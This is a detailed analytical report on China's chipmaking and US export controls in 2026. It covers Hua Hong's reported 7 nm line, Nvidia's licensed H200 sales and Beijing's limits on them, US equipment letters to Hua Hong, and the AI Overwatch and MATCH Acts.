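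Early commentators differed mainly in how much weight they gave to the small volume. Reuters called the development a major milestone in China's efforts to become self-sufficient in technology. The DIGITIMES reporter Li wrote in *China's Hua Hong reportedly develops 7nm process* that it could mark a significant shift for the company, though the headline also included the question "breakthrough or bottleneck?". Two days after the report, the research firm Trivium China was more guarded, writing in *Hua Hong eyes 7nm chip production* (2026) that Hua Hong would be the second 7 nm foundry if it succeeded, and adding a reservation about the initial volume.

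heise online was the most sceptical. It expected the line's capacity at the end of 2026 to be enough mainly for small-scale production, and it warned that multi-patterning would lower the yield. It suggested that Huali might concentrate on AI processors, because cost matters less for them than for phone chips. That makes commercial sense, although the larger dies of AI processors would reduce the yield further. Reuters noted that analysts still considered even SMIC's yields weak, and SMIC had been shipping 7 nm-class chips for almost five years.

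A few thousand wafers a month is negligible next to TSMC's output. But an extra 3,000 would add at least 15% to Nikkei's figure for all of China's relatively advanced chips, if Huali's yield were similar to that of the existing plants. That would help Chinese chip designers competing for capacity at SMIC, even in the first year.

### Statements since the report

None of Hua Hong, Huawei or the Chinese government appears to have confirmed or denied the report since. Hua Hong's listed company has mostly talked about its older processes. It published its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 26 March, ten days after the Reuters article. The letter to shareholders in the mainland edition, *2025 年年度报告* (2026), described speciality processes as the company's core strategy. This was accurate for the listed company but did not address what the rest of the group was doing.

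Bai came closer to the subject on the May earnings call. An analyst asked whether President Trump's visit to China, under way that day, would help the company buy equipment for its Wuxi expansion. Bai answered that American export controls had not affected purchases for the new plant there, "all the press reports notwithstanding". He did not say which reports he meant. By then the press had reported American restrictions on equipment for Hua Hong as well as the original 7 nm story. His answer was about a plant for 40 nm chips, so it neither confirmed nor contradicted either report.

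Bai was more revealing when the same analyst asked about a new subsidiary for advanced packaging. He said that it belonged to Hua Hong Group, not the listed company, and that he helps coordinate technology and capacity plans among the group's companies. He is therefore likely to know whether the group has a 7 nm line. The packaging business would also be useful to a group that wanted to make AI processors, although many other chips use advanced packaging.

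Hua Hong Group has been open about working with other Chinese chip companies. Headlines in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Hua Hong Semiconductor* report a joint venture with SMIC in May 2026 to supply materials and reduce dependence on the United States. In October, the group signed strategic agreements with four Chinese equipment makers. The materials venture makes a technology licence from SMIC somewhat more plausible, since it shows that the two rivals can cooperate when they have a common interest.

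The strongest support for the Reuters report has come from US officials. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China* (2026) summarises a second Reuters report, from April, that officials believed two Hua Hong plants might be involved in making China's most advanced chips. US officials can draw on intelligence and on equipment makers' sales records, which journalists rarely see, but they acted only weeks after the first Reuters report and may have relied partly on it.

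## Nvidia's licensed sales to China, December 2025 to December 2026

Two months before Reuters reported on Huali, Washington opened a legal route for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, an AI processor well ahead of anything a Chinese foundry could make. The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Huali's prospects depend partly on how many H200s reach China, because a company that can get them has less reason to buy processors from a new line with poor yields. Few had arrived by December 2026, more because of Beijing's actions than Washington's.

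### The H200 decision and its terms

According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, and AMD its comparable MI325X, to customers in China in return for a 25% payment to the US government. Trump had recently met President Xi Jinping, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months.

The detailed conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The bureau is the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. Its officials had previously presumed that they would refuse any application to send such chips to China. They now consider each application individually, provided the seller certifies several things, including that:

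- the exports will not delay American customers' orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them;
- China will receive no more than half as much computing power, in that model of chip, as customers in the United States have received since its launch;
- the buyer has no military use for the chips and will screen anyone who rents computing time on them;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment.

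The government collects its 25% as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States, pay the tariff and submit them for testing before sending them to China. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia can't ship directly from Taiwan because officials still presume denial of licences for shipments from any country other than the United States, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the administration chose a tariff on imports.

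### How the H200 compares with Huawei's chips

The rule covers only chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes (TB) per second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can exchange data with its memory.

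The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The table's scores for other makers' chips are calculated the same way from the makers' published specifications. The Ascend 910C's score is based on the speed of a system of 384 of these chips, as given in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

| Processor | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth |
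|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 TB/s |
| *Ceiling in the US rule* | *21,000* | *6.5 TB/s* |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1.6 TB/s |

The MI325X fits only just under the first ceiling, which suggests that officials chose the number with that chip in mind.

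The Ascend 950PR, Huawei's main AI processor in 2026, has about half the computing power of the H200 and a third of its memory bandwidth. It even scores below the 910C, probably in part because its dies are smaller. But the 950PR can work directly with 8-bit numbers, which many recent AI models use, so in practice it can be faster than the 910C. No other Chinese processor could do this when Tom's Hardware described the 950PR.

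Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H200 and Nvidia's older H100. This is hard to reconcile with the published specifications, because the H100 computes as fast as the H200 and differs mainly in its memory. The article also gives an estimate that the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China. It says nobody can verify this, because the comparison uses a 4-bit format that the H20 does not support natively.

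Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its 384-processor system is very powerful but draws nearly four times as much electricity as comparable Nvidia systems. Huawei's 950PR chip is mainly for inference, which means running a finished AI model. Training a new model is more demanding, and Huawei scheduled its training chip, the 950DT, for the fourth quarter of 2026. Chinese companies therefore wanted Nvidia's H200 most for training.

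### Beijing's limits on purchases

China's government did not welcome the H200. By January, Trump's adviser David Sacks was saying China was "rejecting" it, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

The two governments' instructions also conflicted. US officials required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing had told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Some time after April, Tom's Hardware reported that customers had placed orders but that the stalemate at customs had stopped every shipment.

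Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had softened their position, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to put Chinese processors first for inference. This division made sense for Beijing because it allowed in foreign chips where Chinese ones were weakest and protected inference, the part of the market that suited the 950PR.

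By early November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, one person told Reuters. Two people said about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports (Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

Chinese companies clearly wanted more Nvidia chips than their government allowed. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Both prices come from a single person, but one would expect prices to rise sharply when buyers compete for a small supply.

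AsiaOne also mentions an earlier Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export rules. At list price the orders came to more than $35 billion, almost three times what Huawei expected to earn from AI processors in 2026. Large customers rarely pay list price, and Nvidia may not deliver all the cards, but companies that could not get enough H200s were still prepared to spend heavily on these cards.

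### Nvidia's sales and the November halt

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue of $115.8 billion. In August, it had forecast revenue of about $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. The sales to China therefore account for almost a third of the amount by which Nvidia beat its forecast.

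The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. It would pay for all of them only at $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. At an assumed $30,000 each, it would pay for about 80,000, which is consistent with several companies receiving about 10,000 each. The US volume limit would also permit 600,000 only if Nvidia had already shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to customers in the United States. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or may have counted it under another country. Reuters' two sources may also have given too high a number.

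On 17 November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter again assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to the summary of the company's filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

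The simplest explanation is that Nvidia saw little point in sending more chips while hundreds of thousands were waiting for Beijing's approval. But Nvidia also had political reasons to be careful. On the day of the announcement it set up a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), and the Commerce Department had issued stricter export rules the day before. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported.

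The halt was narrower than some headlines suggested. Kress was speaking about licensed Hopper products, and the forecast leaves out only data-centre computing. If Nvidia counts the RTX Pro 5500 as a graphics product, it could still sell the card in China without contradicting either statement.

### Whether the sales slow Chinese chipmaking

Huang was the best-known advocate of selling to China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", and in another interview he said US export policy had "already largely backfired". The administration made a similar case for the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License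 Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

According to this argument, a company that buys Nvidia chips writes its programs with Nvidia's CUDA software, and rewriting them for Huawei's chips later would be expensive. It also orders fewer processors from Huawei, which then orders fewer wafers from SMIC or Huali. Losing those orders would reduce the foundry's income and slow its progress on yield.

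Senators from both parties oppose the sales. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called selling advanced chips to China "bad in the short run and worse in the long run", because China would use the technology, copy it and put American companies out of business. Tom Cotton, a Republican, said that adversaries must not get America's most advanced AI technology. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) published both statements in May. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, adds that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese customers for scarce chips. On this view, China will build its own industry whatever Nvidia does, and H200s would give it more computing power in the meantime.

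The disagreement is largely about whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or manufacturing capacity. If they lack customers, each imported H200 takes a sale from them. If they can already sell everything they make, imports add to China's computing power without reducing their sales.

Manufacturing capacity for Huawei's AI chips was short in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expected its revenue from AI processors to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion, based on orders it had already received. It planned to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips, but demand was likely to exceed that, and the chip's price had reportedly risen by about 20%. Some of the demand came from DeepSeek's V4 model, which was released in April and optimised for Ascend processors. Alibaba and Tencent offered it on their cloud services within hours. With demand this high, SMIC would probably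 have lost few orders, if any, had Nvidia sold more H200s in China.

Huawei's sales rose as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 66% in 2024, as estimated by the research firm Bernstein, to zero, by Huang's own account. But Huawei's expected growth of 60% is no faster than the growth TrendForce had projected for the whole Chinese market for high-end AI chips. If the market grew as projected, Huawei gained little or no share in a year when its strongest competitor was almost absent. This again suggests that what SMIC could make limited Huawei's sales.

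The argument about dependence is stronger for software. Huawei's rival to CUDA reportedly has more than four million developers but is still much less widely used, and prices on the unofficial market show how much Chinese companies valued Nvidia's chips. But DeepSeek's work with Huawei shows that a leading developer can switch, at least for inference. The more serious problem is that American licences can keep Chinese companies dependent only if Beijing lets them buy the chips. Sacks had noticed this in January, before Nvidia had delivered any licensed H200s.

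The opponents were right that even limited sales add a meaningful amount of computing power. If Nvidia sold 80,000 H200s in the autumn quarter, those chips had about as much computing power as 160,000 of Huawei's 950PRs, or about a fifth of the 950PRs Huawei planned to make in the whole year. Warren's warning about copying is less convincing for the H200, because Huawei can already design large AI processors and studying the chip would not give SMIC the EUV machines it lacks.

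If Chinese foundries expanded faster than demand, they would start to lose orders to imported chips, and Huang's argument about lost revenue would be stronger than it was in 2026.

### The terms of the AI Overwatch Act

Some members of Congress wanted to write limits on chip sales into law. The Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act dates from 30 April 2026. Its lead sponsor is Jim Banks, a Republican, and its co-sponsors come from both parties, according to BillTrack50. In July, Banks got the bill into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. By 3 December, congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final version, which Congress had not yet passed.

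WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reproduces Banks's summary of the July text, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the terms as they stood in December. The main ones are:

- For at least 18 months, Nvidia and other companies could not sell Blackwell-class chips to China or other "countries of concern".
- Before licensing less advanced AI chips, such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity, break existing controls or give unauthorised users remote access.
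- Congress would have 30 days to block each licence.
- Sellers would need specific licences, because the department could no longer give blanket approvals.

Most of this resembles existing policy. Trump had already prohibited sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and the January rule requires similar assurances about supply. The main difference is that no president could lift the Blackwell ban alone during the 18 months, whereas Trump allowed H200 sales without a vote in Congress.

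Nvidia may lose its current licences. According to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, the bill as introduced would have terminated existing licences for countries of concern, but Banks's summary in July did not mention this. If the provision is still in the bill, Nvidia would have to apply again before it could resume H200 sales.

Nvidia's position seems to have changed. In 2025 it lobbied successfully against a similar proposal by Banks, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against that bill, and accused Huang of now claiming to support the new legislation.

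Beijing objected to the AI Overwatch Act and two related bills in July. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing has itself been reluctant to allow H200 imports, so its objection makes more sense for the related MATCH Act, which concerns the machines that Chinese foundries need.

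### What a closed market would mean for Chinese foundries

The AI Overwatch Act would not by itself close the Chinese market to Nvidia, which could still apply to sell H200s there. But by December 2026, Beijing's limits and Nvidia's halt had left Chinese companies with few legal ways to get new Nvidia data-centre chips.

The Commerce Department had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad as an alternative. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending such chips to any overseas data centre that provides Chinese companies with significant computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

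The same rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to get advanced chips from foreign foundries. As a result, fewer Chinese designers will be able to use TSMC, and the rest will have to compete for capacity at SMIC and, if its line works, Huali.

The stockpile in Hong Kong gives an idea of how much demand could move to Chinese foundries. Huawei would need about 1.2 million 950PRs to match the computing power of 600,000 H200s, well above its planned output for 2026. A wafer has room for roughly 140 of the 950PR's 400 mm² dies. At a yield of 30%, about 42 would work, enough for 21 two-die processors. The 1.2 million processors would therefore take about 57,000 wafers, or almost 5,000 a month for a year, at least comparable to Huali's whole planned starting capacity.

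The actual shift would be smaller, because some companies would buy RTX cards or smuggled chips instead, and others would buy nothing. It would also take time. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a new wafer into finished Ascend processors, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC. Even if SMIC had spare capacity and Huawei had enough HBM, a customer that ordered from Huawei on the day of Nvidia's announcement would get its processors in July 2027 at the earliest.

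Chinese foundries already had more orders than they could fill, so a closed market would mainly improve their bargaining position. Customers without alternatives will accept higher prices and lower yields, and are more likely to risk a design on an unproven line such as Huali's. But the Blackwell ban alone would give Huali little long-term security, because a new line needs steady orders for many years and the ban could expire in mid-2028 if it took effect in December 2026. Beijing's import limits have no announced end date, and Beijing has a direct interest in keeping Huali's line busy.

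## April to December 2026: US restrictions on equipment for Hua Hong

In the week of 20 April 2026, five weeks after Reuters reported on the 7 nm process, the US Commerce Department ordered several chip equipment companies to stop certain shipments to Hua Hong. Congress was already considering a broader measure, the MATCH Act, which would also restrict Dutch and Japanese suppliers. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet held the final vote.

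### The April letters

The Commerce Department declined to comment on its orders. Public information about them comes mainly from a Reuters report by Karen Freifeld on 28 April, which cited two people familiar with the matter. They said at least a few companies had received letters, and believed these included Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, the leading American equipment makers.

The letters restrict tools and other materials for two plants, Fab 6 and Fab 8a, where US officials believe Hua Hong may make China's most advanced chips. Fab 6 is the reported site of the 7 nm work. Fab 8a does not appear on Huali's website, and Freifeld's sources believed it was still under construction.

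Hua Hong has not said who owns Fab 8a. If the group is building it for advanced chips, it probably belongs to the unlisted side of the business. Company B, one of the two foundry companies that Hua Hong would not name to the Shanghai exchange, would then be a plausible owner. A new plant would also help explain why shareholders subscribed about 27.6 billion yuan of new capital in April 2025, a large sum for a business adding only one small line to Fab 6.

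Freifeld's article also cited other sources who told Reuters that Huawei was planning to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong, a claim that was not in the March report. The move would make Huawei a customer of the line as well as a collaborator on the technology. Reuters gave no date or volume for the move and did not say how many people had described it.

### How an is-informed letter works

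The Commerce Department can use an is-informed letter to tell a company that it now needs a licence for particular shipments. Sending a letter is faster than writing a public rule, but it binds only the company that receives it.

The October 2022 rules already covered equipment for any Chinese plant that makes advanced logic chips, but it can be hard to know which plants those are. Huali lists Fab 6 as a 28 and 22 nm plant, so a supplier could reasonably have concluded that the rules did not apply there. A supplier can no longer conclude that after receiving a letter that names the plant.

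The department used the same method in 2022, when it sent letters to Nvidia and AMD about their best AI chips, and to Lam, Applied Materials and KLA about shipments to advanced Chinese plants. It later turned those restrictions into rules that covered more companies. The Trump administration has sent such letters fairly often but has not always followed them with regulations, and it does not appear to have issued any for Hua Hong by December 2026. In November, a growing number of lawmakers were criticising Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

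### Lost sales and share prices

On the day of Freifeld's report, shares in Applied Materials fell 5.8%, KLA 4.7% and Lam 3.1%. These falls are a poor guide to how much each company sold to Hua Hong. Lam's shares fell least, though it earned about 35% of its recent quarterly revenue in China, compared with roughly 30% for Applied Materials, according to figures relayed by TrendForce. Investors may have worried more about further letters than about Hua Hong's orders.

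One of Freifeld's sources said suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a plant under construction or one changing over to more advanced chips. Fab 8a fits the first description and Fab 6 the second. A line for a few thousand wafers a month would hardly account for losses of that size, so if the source was right, suppliers were probably expecting large orders for Fab 8a.

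### Steps that depend on American tools

Lam mainly supplies etching and deposition tools, Applied Materials supplies those and ion implanters, and KLA supplies machines that measure wafers and find defects. Multi-patterning makes Huali especially dependent on etching and deposition.

A plant can run only as fast as its slowest stage. Suppose Huali has enough machines for 5,000 wafers a month at every stage except one type of etching, for which it has three machines that can each handle 1,000. The line could then make only 3,000 wafers a month, and buying more lithography machines would not help. The US can therefore slow an expansion without cutting off every kind of tool, provided that Huali cannot get the blocked tools elsewhere.

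Huali could replace American equipment more easily for some steps than for others. For etching and deposition, it could turn to Japanese, Dutch or Chinese suppliers. Implantation is harder because both leading suppliers, Applied Materials and Axcelis, are American. Inspection may be the hardest, since KLA dominates it and has no proven Chinese rival for the most demanding tasks.

Fab 6 has some protection in all these areas because it could move machines from its older lines, while Fab 8a would have to buy nearly everything new.

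### Gaps in the letters

Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Freifeld that the letters were an "overdue and welcome first step". But he said they would have no effect unless they covered everything American toolmakers ship, including from their overseas subsidiaries. If a letter restricts only exports from the United States, a company might legally send the same tool from a factory in Asia. McGuire probably overstates the problem, since Huali would still lose any machines made only in American factories. Reuters' sources did not say whether the letters covered the subsidiaries.

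Foreign suppliers are a larger gap in the restrictions. A US letter to Lam does not stop Tokyo Electron from selling a competing etcher, and Freifeld noted that Hua Hong might be able to replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. ASML could also still supply part of the Chinese market. In the spring of 2026, the Dutch government required a licence only for ASML's more advanced immersion machines going to certain Chinese companies and, unlike the United States, allowed ASML to service and repair equipment in China, according to Bits&Chips.

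The letters also probably came after most of the tools for the first few thousand wafers a month were in place, since Biren was reportedly already using the line for a tape-out. Those tools still need spare parts. Hua Hong had stockpiled parts at Fab 5 and would have had even more reason to do so at Fab 6, but a stockpile eventually runs out, and it does not help with faults that only the manufacturer's engineers can fix.

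Altogether, the letters are more likely to have limited how far Huali can expand than to have stopped it from starting.

Neither Hua Hong nor the Chinese government is known to have answered the letters directly. On 4 June He Yongqian, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, accused the United States of repeatedly abusing export controls in the name of national security. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) shows that she was answering a question about a later American move to close chip-related "regulatory loopholes".

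### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress were already worried about foreign suppliers in October 2025, when the House committee on competition with China reported that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, or 39% of the main suppliers' global revenue. The committee recommended a broader ban on DUV immersion machines, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*.

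Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House on 2 April 2026, about three weeks before the letters. He introduced it with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the China committee, and members of both parties. The sponsors wanted companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron to face the same restrictions as their American competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026).

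Two Republicans, Pete Ricketts and James Risch, and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, introduced the Senate version on 13 April, which the U.S. Congress published as *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Under that text, the process would run as follows:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments would list the equipment and the plants to restrict. They would start negotiating at once with the countries that make such equipment.
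2. Within 150 days, Commerce would restrict the equipment produced in the United States. The two departments would also certify, for each allied country, either that it had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed.
3. If a country was making concrete progress, the departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. If diplomacy had failed, Commerce would apply American controls to that country's exports itself.

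The last step depends on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain foreign goods. Washington used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML's lithography machines and Tokyo Electron's etchers rely on American technology to some degree. If the companies ignored the controls, the United States could in theory fine them, seize assets or cut off their supply of that technology. Under the Senate text, any amount of American content would meet the threshold.

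The equipment list includes all DUV immersion machines and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. Officials would restrict a tool that is not on the list only if China and the other "countries of concern" could not meet 75% of their own demand for it with tools that foreign chipmakers would accept in place of the market leader's. Restricting a machine that China can already make well would mostly reduce foreign suppliers' sales.

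### What naming Hua Hong would change

The Senate text names Hua Hong Semiconductor, the listed company, which probably does not own Fab 6. But the restrictions also cover any plant under common ownership or control with a named company. Hua Hong Group controls both the listed company and the unlisted businesses, so Fab 6 and Fab 8a would fall under the restrictions regardless of what officials decided about the 7 nm evidence.

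The listed company could lose much more than it has so far. Its Wuxi plants make chips at 40 nm and above, which the 2022 rules largely did not restrict. Under the Senate text, suppliers would need licences to ship almost any equipment to these plants, and officials would refuse the licences. That would threaten the company's planned expansion, which depends heavily on foreign equipment. Investors would therefore face risk from the 7 nm project even though it lies outside the listed company.

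Manufacturers in the United States and abroad objected to the bill's first version, and by 16 April Baumgartner was preparing a substitute without many of its restrictions, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). The substitute dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam and Tokyo Electron make, but kept the ban on ASML's immersion machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

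The table compares the Senate bill with the House substitute, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The last column shows what Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported about the early December agreement.

| | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April | Agreement, early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Hua Hong | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
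| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Servicing restricted tools in China | Licence, which officials would refuse | Licence, with no policy of refusal | US permission required |
| Expires | No | After five years | Not reported |

Under the House text, a Hua Hong plant would face restrictions only if it was "engaged in the production" of advanced chips. Officials already suspect Fab 6, but they would need to conclude that it was producing such chips and not just developing a process. Fab 8a might avoid restrictions until it opened, even though a ban on new tools would have the most effect on a plant still under construction. The Wuxi plants would be largely unaffected.

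The change to the servicing rule matters for all of them. Both texts define servicing to include calibration, repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. A lithography machine needs regular adjustment, especially when a plant uses it for multi-patterning, so Huali could gradually lose the use of machines it already owned if servicing were banned. The effect of a licence requirement would depend on how strict officials chose to be, and a president who wanted better relations with Beijing could approve nearly every application.

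### Into the defence bill, June to December

Supporters then looked for a larger bill to attach the measure to. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, every year for more than half a century, so a provision in it is much more likely to become law than a separate bill. In June Baumgartner proposed adding the MATCH Act to the House version. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026) kept the 240 days and the servicing licence, and would have let officials keep some of their reports to Congress confidential.

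By 15 July, multiple sources said that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking exported AI chips. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) called this a big win for the China hawks but warned that much could still change.

Export controls remained a point of conflict with the White House. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that when President Trump met President Xi in September, Schumer and Kim, two of the Senate bill's sponsors, held a news conference with Elizabeth Warren to put pressure on Trump. The April letters had shown the same tension on the administration's side. It restricted tools for Hua Hong shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, but did so through private letters that needed no announcement.

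Support grew in November, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. The episode made lawmakers more eager to act on China generally, though it did not involve chipmaking equipment. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on 12 November that there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports, and Reuters listed the MATCH Act among at least four bills that lawmakers were pressing their colleagues to pass.

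On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement. His support mattered because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defence bill and, according to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Bloomberg expected the leaders to release the defence bill within days, and Congress aimed to vote before its holiday break.

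If Trump signed the bill on 15 December, the 150 days would end on 14 May 2027. An extension of 90 days, if the final text still allows one, would move the deadline to 12 August. Until the deadline, Chinese plants could buy whatever the Dutch and Japanese governments still permitted. Both April versions mention the danger of stockpiling and require officials to report what they are doing to prevent it before they can extend the deadline. In April, Moolenaar warned Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

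### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government initially refused to comment on a bill in another country's parliament. By May, however, the Dutch minister Sjoerdsma was saying publicly that "every country is responsible for its own laws", Tom's Hardware reported. In October the government wanted Congress to drop the bill, and in November Dutch members of parliament backed its position. Some also called for European measures to protect ASML, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

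The Netherlands objects to the MATCH Act mainly because the act would let Washington impose restrictions on a Dutch company, and it would object even if it agreed with every restriction. It has already restricted ASML's sales under American pressure, and it joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains, while the dispute continued. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, made the same point when he said that allies should settle export controls by consultation (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

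European officials have also had trouble finding anyone to consult. One senior official said the White House answered the EU's questions only by calling the bill an initiative of Congress. The act would give the administration five months to negotiate an agreement, though the administration has not publicly asked for one.

China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usual estimate of the servicing revenue at risk, and up to $9 billion for all its Chinese sales. JP Morgan expects a smaller loss, about 10% of ASML's forecast revenue in 2028. That is half of China's present share, so the bank presumably thinks ASML would keep some Chinese business or sell some of the machines elsewhere.

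The bill's supporters reply that restrictions on American companies achieve little while competitors can take over the orders. Tokyo Electron, for example, could win any orders that Lam loses at Fab 6 because of the April letters. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, presents the bill as a way to close this gap. Ricketts argues that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to stop it from building its own chip industry. Moolenaar told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that the Netherlands had the same security interest as the United States, and that Beijing would "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market".

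### Beijing's objections and possible retaliation

In April, Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, accused the United States of using pretexts to coerce other countries into a "technological blockade against China". In July, when the three bills were about to go into the Senate's defence bill, the embassy said that Washington should "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", according to Chow.

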